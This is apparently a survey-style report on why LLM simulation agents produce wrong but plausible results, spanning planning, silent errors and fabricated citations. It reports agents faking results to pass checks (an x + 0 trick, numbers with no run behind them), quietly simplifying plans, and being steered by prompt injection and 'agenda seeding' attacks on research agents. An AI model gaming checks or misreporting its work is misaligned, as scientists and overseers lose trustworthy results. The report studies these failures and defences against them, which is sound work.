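# How tool-using language-model agents fail in scientific simulation work

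## What a simulation agent does and how its errors are classified

A simulation agent is a program that carries out a computational study at the request of a scientist or engineer. Its core is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The software around the model acts on some of that text by running a program, querying a database, writing an input file or submitting a job to a shared computer. A user can ask such an agent how fast lithium moves through a battery electrolyte and get back a number with a plot and a short report. Publications on agents for materials research have increased markedly since 2023, according to *Computational materials agents* (Hu and Wang, 2026), and the agents that run calculations mostly simulate atoms and electrons. The number an agent returns can be wrong even when every program finished without an error message.

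### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Most actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, a search or a database query. The cycle stops when the model declares the task complete, gives up, or reaches a fixed limit on turns.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, divides an agent into four parts: a planner, a memory, an action space and a verifier. The planner splits the question into subtasks, using context from the memory. The agent then acts through the action space, which is the set of programs, search engines and instruments it can use. The verifier checks each intermediate result and either stores it in memory or sends the work back to the planner. The same language model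 often serves as both planner and verifier, which weakens the check, because a misunderstanding that led the model to choose a setting may also lead it to approve that setting.

The program around the model is called the harness. It determines what the model sees, which tools it can call, when checks run and when the work stops. An agent's results depend a good deal on its harness. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 urban wind simulation tasks, and it earned credit for its numbers on 6 of them. With the same model and budget but a harness that checked the deliverables against the task's requirements and the raw data, it earned credit on 17.

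*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents Paimon, a system with a central agent, the orchestrator, and several specialised sub-agents, the executors. The orchestrator reads the user's question, retrieves a written procedure from a store of expert knowledge and assigns subtasks to the executors. Each executor handles one scientific package: PACKMOL packs molecules into a box, LAMMPS runs the simulation, and Freud analyses the output. To simulate a system at 300 K for one nanosecond, for example, the LAMMPS executor searches the LAMMPS manual, writes an input script and receives the result of an automatic dry run that tests the syntax. A committee of other language models, the critic, reads the executor's whole history and votes on whether the job may start. If the committee approves, the program Slurm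 schedules the job on a computer cluster. The job's output and error messages return to the executor, which reports to the orchestrator.

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently. It uses a supervisor, one agent for the physics, another for the computer cluster, and a third that diagnoses calculations that fail to converge. All of them write to a shared memory, the "canvas", because agents in long development runs lost track of what they had already done. A single general-purpose coding agent can also do the whole job if the simulation software works through text files and typed commands. According to Hu and Wang, separate roles make the handovers between agents visible, but an error can pass from one agent to the next at every handover.

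### Three kinds of simulation

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move over time. The program computes the force on each atom from an energy function $V$ of all the atomic positions, $\mathbf{F}_i = -\partial V/\partial \mathbf{q}_i$, uses the forces to move the atoms forward by one short time step, and repeats. The step is on the order of a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ s), so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. It must be shorter than the period of the fastest vibration in the system, as Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) explain in *MDGYM*, a benchmark of such simulations. The energy function, or force field, approximates the forces that quantum mechanics would give, and many recent ones are machine-learning models. The user also chooses an ensemble, which specifies the quantities held constant. The NVT ensemble holds the number of atoms, the volume and the temperature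 constant, and NPT holds pressure constant instead of volume.

Density functional theory calculates how electrons are distributed around a given arrangement of atomic nuclei, and from this the energy and structure of the material. Its central approximation is the exchange-correlation functional, a formula for the part of the electrons' interaction that is impractical to compute exactly. Calculations on crystals also depend on numerical settings, including the plane-wave cutoff (how fine a set of waves represents the electrons), the k-points (how densely the program samples the electron states of a repeating crystal) and the smearing (how sharply it separates filled from empty states). These choices can change the scientific answer. Wang and colleagues tested their system on the known puzzle of where a carbon monoxide molecule settles on a platinum surface, because the predicted site is sensitive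 to the settings.

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates the flow of gases and liquids. A CFD program divides the space into a mesh of small cells and solves the equations of motion for the fluid in each cell. The engineer supplies the geometry and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at inlets, outlets and walls, and then chooses a solver and a time step. OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source package, stores all of this in plain text files that agents can read and edit directly. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) keep an engineer closely involved in the set-up because a run can complete even when the geometry is wrong or one inlet has been confused with another.

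### What the agents do in 2026

Users typically ask a simulation agent for a relaxed crystal structure, a band structure, an adsorption energy or a diffusion coefficient. Hu and Wang find that most reported successes come from scaffolded settings, in which someone has fixed the software, the type of task and the expected output beforehand. The agent then fills in the details of an existing outline.

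The study by Xiao and colleagues is a good example of useful work under such conditions. An engineer and a coding agent (the model GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex) built a simulation of liquid flow in an injector, and the engineer reviewed the first three geometries in detail. The agent then turned the repeated operations into scripts, which ran the remaining 137 designs on a remote cluster. All 140 simulations and their post-processing finished. But by that stage the agent had few physical decisions left to make, so the result supports using reviewed procedures at least as much as it supports using agents.

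Wang and colleagues propose a scale from L0 to L5 for how much of a study the machine takes over from the human. Conventional automated pipelines are at L1 because their logic is fixed in advance and cannot respond to unforeseen failures. Wang and colleagues rate their own system as an enhanced L2, approaching L3, which implies that a human expert still does much of the scrutiny. A system that removes the expert has to replace that scrutiny as well as the labour.

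### A running example: lithium ions in an electrolyte

Park and colleagues test Paimon mainly on one calculation, which is long enough to show most of what can go wrong. The user asks for the diffusion coefficient of lithium ions in a liquid electrolyte at about room temperature and specifies which machine-learning force field to use. The electrolyte is the salt LiPF₆ dissolved in one of three organic carbonates. The work has five stages and takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor.

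| Stage | What the agent does | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Works out how many molecules of each kind match the requested concentration, packs them into a box and relaxes the structure | 950–1,150 atoms; largest force on any atom below 2.0 eV/Å |
| Pre-equilibration | Gives hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium and lets the liquid settle at constant pressure | 1 ns, time step 2 fs, 298 K, 1 atm |
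| Equilibration | Restores the true hydrogen mass and continues at constant pressure | 0.4 ns, time step 1 fs |
| Production run | Finds the snapshot whose density lies closest to the average of the last 0.2 ns and continues from it at constant volume | 1.1 ns |
| Diffusivity | Measures how far the lithium ions have travelled and fits a straight line | Fit over 10–67% of the run; $R^2$ of at least 0.97 |

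The tritium mass is a trick to save time. Hydrogen is the lightest atom and vibrates fastest, so it limits the time step; a threefold heavier atom vibrates more slowly and tolerates a longer one. The diffusion coefficient $D$ comes from the mean-squared displacement, the average squared distance of the ions from where they started. In three dimensions and over long times this distance grows in proportion to time $t$:

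$$\langle |\mathbf{r}(t)-\mathbf{r}(0)|^2 \rangle = 6Dt$$

The answer is the slope of the fitted line divided by six. If the fit is poor ($R^2$ below 0.97), the procedure is to run the simulation for another nanosecond.

Each stage starts from the output of the one before. For example, starting the production run from the wrong snapshot gives the whole run the wrong density, so the ions move too fast or too slowly in a simulation that otherwise looks normal.

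### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues classify errors by their effect on the result and by whether they are noticeable. A benign error departs from the instructions but leaves the result valid. A loud error is noticeable because the program crashes or the result is obviously unphysical. With a silent error, the run completes and produces data that are plausible but wrong.

Their main illustration uses the time step alone. The user asks for 2 fs:

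- With 1 fs the simulation needs twice as many steps to cover the same time, and the physics is sound. The error is benign.
- With 3 fs the simulation runs to the end, but its thermodynamics are corrupt. The error is silent.
- With 10 fs the simulation crashes at once. The error is loud.

The middle case, the 3 fs run, is the worst of the three, although its mistake is much smaller than the one that causes the crash. A crash wastes some computing time, but the agent can read the error message and try again. The 3 fs run finishes without crashing, and its faulty diffusion coefficient goes into a report.

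The boundaries between error classes are gradual, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and they also depend on context. In the running example, a 2 fs time step is correct during pre-equilibration, while hydrogen has the mass of tritium, but it becomes an error if the agent restores the true mass and forgets to shorten the step. The classification also depends on what the agent tells the user. In tests of the full workflow, Park and colleagues graded an unconverged diffusivity as benign if the agent attached a warning and as silent if it did not.

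An error's class is weak evidence of its cause. Park and colleagues distinguish three causes: the language model fabricates something or fails to follow an instruction; the framework around it lacks the right information; or the fault is in something outside both, such as the force field or the published source of the procedure. Any of these can produce a silent error.

Other researchers have arrived at similar categories with different software. Wang and colleagues separate in-execution failures, where a calculation stops or does not converge, from post-execution failures, where it finishes with a result that conflicts with earlier work or expected behaviour. This division is based on when the failure appears, so a post-execution failure can still be loud. For example, a simulation accidentally run at 3,000 K instead of 300 K may well finish, but with absurd output.

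Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, followed a researcher without training in fluid mechanics who used coding assistants to model the growth of graphene from methane gas. They call a simulation a "false summit" if it converges and looks right but implements the wrong physics. In one example, the assistant chose a transport equation that holds only for constant gas density, although the density in the furnace varied about fourfold. The model lost methane for purely numerical reasons, and the loss looked just like consumption by the growing graphene. They use "silent drift" for an unchecked value that passes from stage to stage. An inlet gas velocity of 14.6 m/s, which should have been 3.45 m/s, went unnoticed for thirteen further prompts. This single case study with one operator cannot show how common such errors are, but it confirms that they occur well outside Paimon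 and molecular dynamics.

A test used by Chiang and He also gives reason to doubt Park and colleagues' claim that only inspecting the simulation script can catch a silent error. The test requires the methane concentration to stay practically uniform when the surface reaction is switched off. The faulty transport equation fails this test, and the failure is visible in the output. A silent error is therefore best understood as one that goes undetected by the checks somebody actually makes.

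### Why a simulation has no test suite

In ordinary software development, a coding agent can correct its code by running tests against known answers, an advantage that simulation agents lack. A programmer who writes a sorting function, for example, knows what it should return and can write tests that fail when it returns anything else. Kumar and colleagues compare a simulation to a laboratory experiment, in which the protocol has to be right and nobody knows the outcome in advance. Researchers compute the diffusion coefficient of a new electrolyte, for instance, because they don't already know it.

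In software engineering, a test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct, and the frequent lack of one is called the oracle problem (*LLM-Based Test Oracles*, 2026). The problem is much older than language models. In *Testing Scientific Software*, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies, all published before 2013, and listed reasons why scientific programs are hard to test. Often the correct answer is not yet known, or the output is too complex for anyone to say what it should look like. The underlying model may be uncertain and permit several acceptable answers. Even with a reference value, it is hard to decide how close a result must be. Some scientists have had to retract published work because of faults in their code.

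Kumar and colleagues asked five human experts to repeat a sample of their benchmark simulations and accepted any value within 5% of the reference. The experts met that standard for 87 of 95 quantities. The other eight may reflect mistakes or ordinary variation between runs, but these counts aren't enough to tell which.

Some checks do not require a known answer. Energy and momentum should be conserved where the physics requires it, the time step should be short enough, and the simulated box should be large enough that its size does not affect the result. A simulation that violates these conditions is wrong, but meeting them does not show that the force field was suitable.

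Without an oracle, an agent is better at repairing errors that produce a message. In the tests of *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), the agent dealt more easily with missing files and faulty syntax, for which OpenFOAM prints detailed messages, while errors without a message still needed a human. An agent that keeps editing until the messages stop will therefore leave those other errors in place. It may even add some, since a proposed correction can disrupt parts of the input that already worked, one of four recurring failure modes in *Reliability by Architecture* (2026). Asking the agent to confirm its results does not help much either. In the graphene study, the assistant defended wrong results through three revisions of the model, with physical arguments that sounded expert.

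Completion is a poor measure of success for the same reason. In the urban wind tests by Qu and colleagues, the base agent scored full marks or higher for structure, which covers deliverables, run records and raw evidence, on 28 of 30 tasks, but it earned credit for its numbers on only 6 of the 30. Qu and colleagues could see this gap because they had independent reference results. Benchmarks generally have such results and new research does not, so errors are easier to detect in the tests that measure error rates than in the work people will use the agent for.

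### Accidental and induced failures

All the errors described so far are accidental, meaning that nobody wanted them. Some of them look like cheating. Wang and colleagues saw an agent pass an unsupported value through the sum x + 0 so that the log showed a proper calculation as its source. In the *MDGYM* tests, agents reported numbers without having run the computation. Paimon's critic can vote "Malicious" when an executor recognises that it has failed and fabricates a result to get past the checks. This report still counts such a failure as accidental, because no outside party caused it.

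An induced failure is one that somebody deliberately causes, either by asking the agent for something dangerous or by tampering with what it reads. One form of tampering is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a paper, web page or other source and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a sentence hidden in a downloaded article could cause the agent to use a different force field or delete files on the cluster.

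Accidental and induced failures may look identical in the results. A time step of 3 fs corrupts the simulation whether the model misread the manual or an attacker planted the number, and checking the input script against the requested value would catch either. They differ in what testing can show. Accidental failures occur at some rate for a given agent and task, and researchers can estimate that rate with enough repeated runs. For induced failures, they report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal is reached. That rate depends on which attacks they tried, and a real attacker can look for a setting that no check covers.

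## Turning a research question into a simulation plan

A simulation program needs dozens of choices before it can produce the number a researcher asks for. The plan translates the request into calculations, setting out which ones the agent will run, in what order, on what system and until when. Mistakes are easiest to correct at this stage because nothing has run yet. If one goes unnoticed, every later stage can carry out the wrong plan correctly, and checks on syntax or convergence will not reveal the mistake.

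### What the plan must fix

A usable plan specifies the quantity to compute, the system to simulate, the model of its physics, the conditions, the desired accuracy and the stopping rule. In the running example, Park and colleagues gave Paimon a request that left much unspecified, though it looks precise by everyday standards.

| Item | Fixed in the request | Left to the written procedure or the agent |
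|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Diffusion coefficient of the lithium ion | How to average the displacement; which part of the run to fit |
| System | Salt, solvent, and concentration to within 0.1% | Number of molecules and their starting arrangement |
| Model | SevenNet-0, a machine-learning force field | Whether to add a correction for weak attractions between molecules |
| Conditions | 298 K and 1 atm | When to hold the pressure constant and when the volume |
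| Accuracy | "Quick", one trajectory, no repeats | How straight the fitted line must be |
| Stopping rule | Nothing | Length of the run, and when to extend it |

The name of a force field does not fully specify the model. Park and colleagues included the correction for weak attractions when they simulated the liquid electrolyte and left it out for a solid one, in both cases to match earlier published work. A user who specified only "SevenNet-0" might not know about this choice.

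The choice of conditions can greatly change a simulation's result. *Low-Temperature Transport in Li-Ion Battery EC/EMC/FEC Electrolytes* (2026) reports simulations in which lithium diffusivity in a mixed-carbonate electrolyte falls more than tenfold as the temperature drops from 293 K to 238 K. If a research question says only "in the cold", an agent could return correctly computed answers that differ severalfold, depending on the temperature it chooses.

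The required accuracy is the easiest item for users to leave out. The $R^2$ threshold in the running example tests only whether the displacement grows linearly, and gives no error bar for the slope. At about 1 mol/kg, the simulated box holds only seven or eight lithium ions, so results could vary considerably between runs by chance. A request for a single trajectory rules out the repeat runs that would show this variation.

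### Underspecified requests

An agent may misread a vague word in a request, such as "quick". In seven of 30 full runs, the fit fell slightly short of the threshold, and the written procedure called for a longer simulation. The agent extended the simulation in three of these runs, reported the unconverged value with a warning in another three, and reported it without a warning in one. Park and colleagues suspect that the request had some influence, because the agent cited the wish for a "quick" simulation, but they did not repeat the test without the word. "Quick" could mean a short calculation or a lower standard of proof, and the user probably meant only the first.

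Human researchers also differ in how they fill gaps. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which several groups simulated the same systems and got results that differed by more than the statistical uncertainty, partly because of their procedural choices. With an agent, results can vary this way between two runs of the same request. A tighter specification should reduce the variation. In this case, it would be enough to add one sentence stating what the agent must report when the fit is poor.

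An agent can instead ask the user. Paimon's orchestrator can request clarification while it plans, and a preference setting determines how often it stops for confirmation, from never to every stage. Asking too often defeats the purpose of automation, and users soon approve requests without reading them. A reasonable rule is to ask when two readings of the request would give answers that differ by more than the acceptable error, and otherwise to choose one reading and record the choice.

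### Impossible requests

Some requests have no valid answer, and the reason may be hard to see. Concentration in the running example is a molality, the number of moles of salt per kilogram of solvent:

$$m = \frac{n_{\text{salt}}}{n_{\text{solvent}}\,M_{\text{solvent}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of formula units of salt or molecules of solvent, and $M_{\text{solvent}}$ is the solvent's molar mass in kilograms per mole. Suppose a user wants 1 mol/kg of LiPF₆ in dimethyl carbonate, to within 0.1%, in a box of 950 to 1,150 atoms. The salt has 8 atoms per formula unit, and the solvent has 12 per molecule and a molar mass of 0.0901 kg/mol. A box with 8 units of salt and 89 solvent molecules has 1,132 atoms but is 0.2% too dilute. One with 7 units and 78 molecules has 992 atoms and is 0.4% too dilute. No other combination in the range comes closer than 0.2%, so the request is impossible as written.

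Park and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing concentrations for which exactly one composition fits. Ordinary users will not take that care, and the agent can then enlarge the box, loosen the tolerance or ask the user. A concentration error of 0.2% would be harmless for most purposes, but the agent should still state it in the plan, because an agent that relaxes a harmless constraint without saying so may do the same with an important one.

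Other impossible requests concern the physics. A force field with permanent bonds cannot show a molecule decomposing, and a one-nanosecond run cannot show a process that takes microseconds. In both cases the program will still run and produce a stable molecule or an unchanged structure. The agent may then report that the electrolyte is stable, a silent error that was already in the plan.

A request can also require more computing time than is available. A transition state is the highest-energy arrangement that atoms pass through in a reaction. In *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Materials Computation*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) put the time needed to compute one at 36 to 72 hours on a 28-core machine. An agent that agrees to deliver fifty by the next morning will have to cut part of the work.

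### Missing steps, wrong questions and drift

The agent Paimon left out a step when Park and colleagues had it reproduce a published study of a solid electrolyte, Li₆PS₅Cl. Paimon extracted the method from the article and obtained a crystal structure through another agent with access to a materials database. In the real material, some of the sulfur and chlorine ions have swapped places, which affects how easily lithium moves, but the structure didn't include this disorder. The user noticed, Paimon corrected the structure, and the final diffusivities agreed with the published ones. A reader who didn't know about the disorder would have had little reason to object to the plan.

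Steps that are each correct can also fail to fit together. To find a transition state, the agent first relaxes the structures before and after the reaction and then interpolates between them. If it lets the size and shape of the simulation cell change during those relaxations, the two cells no longer match and the interpolation fails. Xia and colleagues found language models making this mistake, which is at least easy to notice because the interpolation fails.

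A calculation can differ from the plan without producing an error. Xia and colleagues also saw models omit the settings that switch on a hybrid functional, a more expensive approximation that researchers often use for band gaps. Without those settings, the widely used program VASP can use an ordinary functional instead and still return a band gap.

Plan drift happens later, when the agent meets a difficulty and simplifies the task instead of solving the problem. Agents attempting machine-learning research on their own have done this. One was supposed to build a planner that searches a tree of possible future actions, but when its training runs timed out, it simplified the design step by step until it was using a basic standard method. In another project, the agent abandoned the central idea because of a single mistake in a comparison model. Agents also lost track of earlier decisions in long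 projects and ran comparison models with different settings from those in the plan. These cases come from a handful of projects outside simulation, so they don't show how often plan drift occurs, but agents have the same incentives to simplify in simulation work. An agent whose job keeps running out of memory can use fewer atoms, a shorter run or a simpler model, and each change makes the next attempt more likely to finish.

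An agent is often right to change its plan. Paimon's orchestrator, for example, may return to an earlier stage or discard a subtask when an intermediate result justifies it. A revision becomes drift when it changes what the result means but the agent still reports the result as the answer to the original question. Comparing the final input files with a saved copy of the approved plan will expose most cases.

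### Fixed, generated and constrained plans

The builder of an agent decides how much freedom the model has in planning. Xia and colleagues allow little, having their agent pick a workflow from a library that experts wrote for VASP and then fill in the parameters at each step. They compared six language models with and without this framework on 80 tasks. The framework raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 66% to 98% and its accuracy from 46% to 73%. These gains can't all be attributed to the fixed plan, because the framework also supplied background knowledge and strict output formats. The models tested are also now old.

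Accuracy exceeded 95% for relaxing structures but stayed low for transition states, even though the agent completed most of those calculations. Xia and colleagues explain that transition states need manual inspection at several points. A fixed workflow repeats an expert's steps but leaves out the judgement the expert applies between them. An agent limited to a library of workflows may also use the closest available one when a request falls outside the library.

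A plan that the model writes from scratch has no such boundary. *QUASAR* (2026) presents this more general kind of system, which coordinates work ranging from quantum-mechanical calculations to classical molecular simulations without extensive manual set-up. But Park and colleagues point out that the same request can lead to a different workflow each time, which undermines averages and comparisons across runs. If an agent studies ten solvents with ten slightly different procedures, part of the ranking may reflect differences between the procedures rather than the solvents.

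In Paimon, the model plans each case itself but follows a procedure written by an expert. This keeps runs comparable and lets the agent follow conditional instructions without anyone programming them. Adding a new type of study requires a new procedure and little or no new code. However, the agent still decides whatever the procedure leaves out, and an error in the procedure affects every run. A language model can also extract the procedure from a published article, which is faster than having an expert write it but brings in the article's omissions and the model's misreadings.

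A fixed workflow is the safest choice for a routine calculation repeated many times. A written procedure suits established methods applied to different materials. Plans that the agent generates from scratch make sense for exploratory work, where no procedure exists yet, but they need the closest human review.

### How a source can change the plan

An agent that reads before it plans, or revises its plan as it reads, lets its sources influence what it looks for. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They studied general research agents that searched the web over many rounds and wrote reports with citations; none ran simulations. Only nine of the 34 earlier security studies they reviewed dealt with planning.

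In an agenda seeding attack, the attacker publishes material that introduces a fictitious evaluation metric but contains no instruction to the agent. An agent comparing products may read about the metric, adopt it as a criterion, search for more information on it and end up ranking the products by it, which favors the attacker's product.

Luo and colleagues carried out 3,520 paired research runs in an offline sandbox, a closed test environment with controlled content, and gave each form of attack the same budget. Agenda seeding made the attacker's target the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Prompt injection and generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI search systems favour them, had almost no effect.

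The defences did poorly. Software that detects injected instructions failed, as expected, because there was no instruction to find. Anchoring the agent to the user's original query also failed, probably because a new criterion can look relevant to that query. Prompting the agent to verify claims made attacks succeed less often but also made the reports less useful. Luo and colleagues proposed tagging information with its origin, which preserved the quality of the reports, but an attacker could defeat this by planting the metric on several sites.

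The percentages do not apply to simulation agents, which mostly compute a specified quantity rather than recommend products. The mechanism could still matter when the request is open-ended, such as "find the best electrolyte for a cold climate". A paper that proposes a new index of cold-weather performance might lead the agent to compute that index instead of the diffusivity or conductivity the user needed. Honest papers often propose new criteria, so the agent cannot simply ignore them. The practical defence is for a person to set the quantity and the basis of comparison before the agent starts reading, and to approve any later change.

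### What to check before approving a plan

A second language model can do part of the review. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for general research agents that examines the plan before execution. It edits plans with minor or moderate faults, halts the work or requests a new plan if the fault is severe, and refers the decision to a person when its confidence is low. Referring only low-confidence cases gives little protection against misunderstandings of the physics, because a model may be completely confident and still wrong. The user also needs to review any edited plan, since the edit may have changed the research question.

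The person who approves a simulation plan should therefore check the following:

- Would the computed number, stated with its unit and conditions, settle the original question? A lithium diffusion coefficient alone does not give the conductivity of an electrolyte, for instance, because the other ions carry current as well.
- Where does each value come from: the request, a written procedure, a publication or the model's own choice? The last group deserves the most attention.
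- Does each step produce what the next one needs, and does the plan undo temporary changes such as the heavier hydrogen mass?
- Can the chosen model, system size and simulated time show the effect at all, and does the estimated cost fit the budget?
- What accuracy will count as sufficient, and what must the agent report if the run ends without reaching it?
- Which changes may the agent make on its own? Moving a job to another processor can be left to it. A different force field, a smaller system, a shorter run or a new criterion should go back to the person who approved the plan.

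## Retrieving literature and checking citations

Throughout a study, a simulation agent uses published material to choose input settings, adapt worked examples from manuals and tutorials, and check its final result against earlier ones. A bad source is especially harmful in the final comparison because it can make that check useless. If an agent compares its diffusion coefficient with a supposed literature value that nobody reported, agreement between the two looks like validation but gives no evidence that the coefficient is correct.

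### Four kinds of failure

An agent's use of a source can fail in four ways:

- The work does not exist. Such a fabricated citation is a different fault from a fabricated result, which is a value that no computation produced.
- The work exists but does not support the claim.
- The work contains the value, but the agent copies it with the wrong unit or uses it for a system it does not fit.
- The agent retrieves an example that resembles the request in wording but describes different physics.

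Fabricated citations attract the most attention, partly because they are easy to count by checking whether each cited title exists. Other citation errors involve real documents, so a reviewer who only opens the link will find nothing wrong.

### Why models invent references

Training teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text, which favours plausible continuations over true ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a fundamental cause of invented content and adds that later training on human ratings can make the problem worse by rewarding confident answers over "I don't know". References are easy to imitate because they have a fixed form, and a model that has seen thousands of papers on battery electrolytes can put together a likely title, a few surnames from the field and a suitable journal.

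*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and found that, in 3,030 responses, none of the models produced a formal citation unless asked for one. An instruction such as "give a source for every setting" may therefore lead an agent to fabricate sources if it has no search tool or no permission to answer that it found nothing.

The same audit tested two ways of spotting fakes. When three or more models gave the same reference, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. But this method favours well-known papers, and an article that reports a setting for one particular material may be too obscure for several models to cite. The second method, a classifier that used only the text of the reference, scored 0.834 on models that were not in its training data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked mainly because invented references list fewer authors. The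 classifier is accurate enough to help decide which references to check first, but not to justify rejecting one.

### Fabricated citations in published papers

Two large citation audits appeared in 2026. In one, published as the letter *Fabricated citations* in The Lancet, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2.47 million biomedical papers from the open part of the PubMed Central archive, dated January 2023 to February 2026. They flagged 4,046 of the 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

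The other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers more fields and uses a different method. Zhao and colleagues took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of formatting faults or gaps in the indexes, so they counted only failures above the rate from before language models came into wide use.

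By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few non-existent references among many real ones. Review removed few of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, and 85.3% were still there in the published versions.

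The two audits give very different rates of fabricated references in biomedical papers. The Lancet figures amount to about one in 24,000 over the whole period, while the estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is roughly one in 370. The rise over time explains only part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier. They also measured how many of their flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabricated ones they missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Zhao and colleagues included a wider range of references, but they estimate a total without identifying individual fabricated references, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their figure.

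Both audits count published papers, not agent runs. An agent's unchecked output may contain more bad references than these papers, because researchers could delete them before submission, or fewer, because some of the researchers probably used chatbots without a search tool. For someone running an agent, the audits are more useful as a warning about what the agent reads. An agent that copies a reference from a genuine paper's bibliography without opening the cited work can pass on someone else's fabrication.

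### Research agents with search tools

A search tool lets an agent cite pages it has retrieved, which should reduce fabrication but does not eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of past web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented by this definition. These figures are approximate, because a real page that has since vanished would also be counted as invented if the archive had missed it.

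Agents that searched in many steps and wrote long reports invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that answered after a single search. But the test included only two such agents, and Google's invented 13.3% while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems combine patterns from several retrieved addresses into a new one, while others may cite only pages they visited.

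Giving a model a link checker can eliminate most dead links in its citations. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each link and looks it up in the archive, and let the models correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. Agent builders should therefore have the surrounding software block dead links instead of leaving the decision to the model.

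A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer general research questions with web search, then fetched each cited page and used a language model to judge it. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

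More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links still worked and the cited pages stayed on topic throughout, so the models were still finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. Their method may overstate the problem somewhat, because the software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. Neither point easily explains the fall from 79% to 17%, unless the longer reports also cited more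 loosely. If simulation agents behave the same way, it is safer to look up one setting at a time and record the supporting passage immediately than to read a hundred pages and write the justification afterwards.

A larger test found a similar problem at a lower rate. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from online expert forums and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they pointed to. The answer distorted its source in 30.6% of cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most of the cited pages supported the answer's claim either fully or not at all.

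Seo and colleagues also checked whether each source was of a suitable type. A personal blog, for example, would be unsuitable for a medical question. The ranking of models partly reversed on this measure. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku, but it misrepresented 42.3% of the sources it cited, compared with 12.3% for Claude Haiku. So even when an agent cites journals and official manuals, a reviewer cannot assume that it has reported them correctly.

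None of these tests involved simulation agents, and all relied on web pages that software could open. Scientific articles are often behind paywalls and often put the settings in a supplementary file. An agent that can read only the abstract may still cite the article for a number that appears only in the supplement, if at all. The rate of unsupported citations could therefore be higher in simulation work than in these tests, but nobody appears to have measured it.

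### Real values in the wrong place

Copying a number without its context produces errors even when the citation is correct. For example, the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS reads the time step in femtoseconds or picoseconds, depending on the unit system declared in the script. An agent that copies a time step of 2 from a femtosecond script into a picosecond script makes the step a thousand times too long, and the simulation fails at once. Copying 0.002 in the opposite direction makes the step a thousand times too short. The physics stays sound, but the same number of steps covers only a thousandth of the intended time, so the ions hardly move.

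An agent can also retrieve a value that has the right unit but describes a different system. Lithium diffusivity, for example, depends so strongly on temperature that a value published for a cold electrolyte cannot serve as a reference for a warm one. Published values may also come from different salt concentrations, solvents or measurement methods, and an agent that extracts only the number and unit loses this information.

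The same risk applies to files. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*, built a system in which one agent finds a force field for the requested material, with help if necessary from another agent that searches the web and downloads the file. The system's results agreed closely with a human expert's, but the expert used the same force-field files and starting structures, so an unsuitable file would have given both the same wrong answer. Vriza and colleagues state that the choice of force field affects the computed properties more than anything else. Their comparison therefore supports the agents' scripts and analysis but does not test the retrieval step.

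### When the words match but the physics does not

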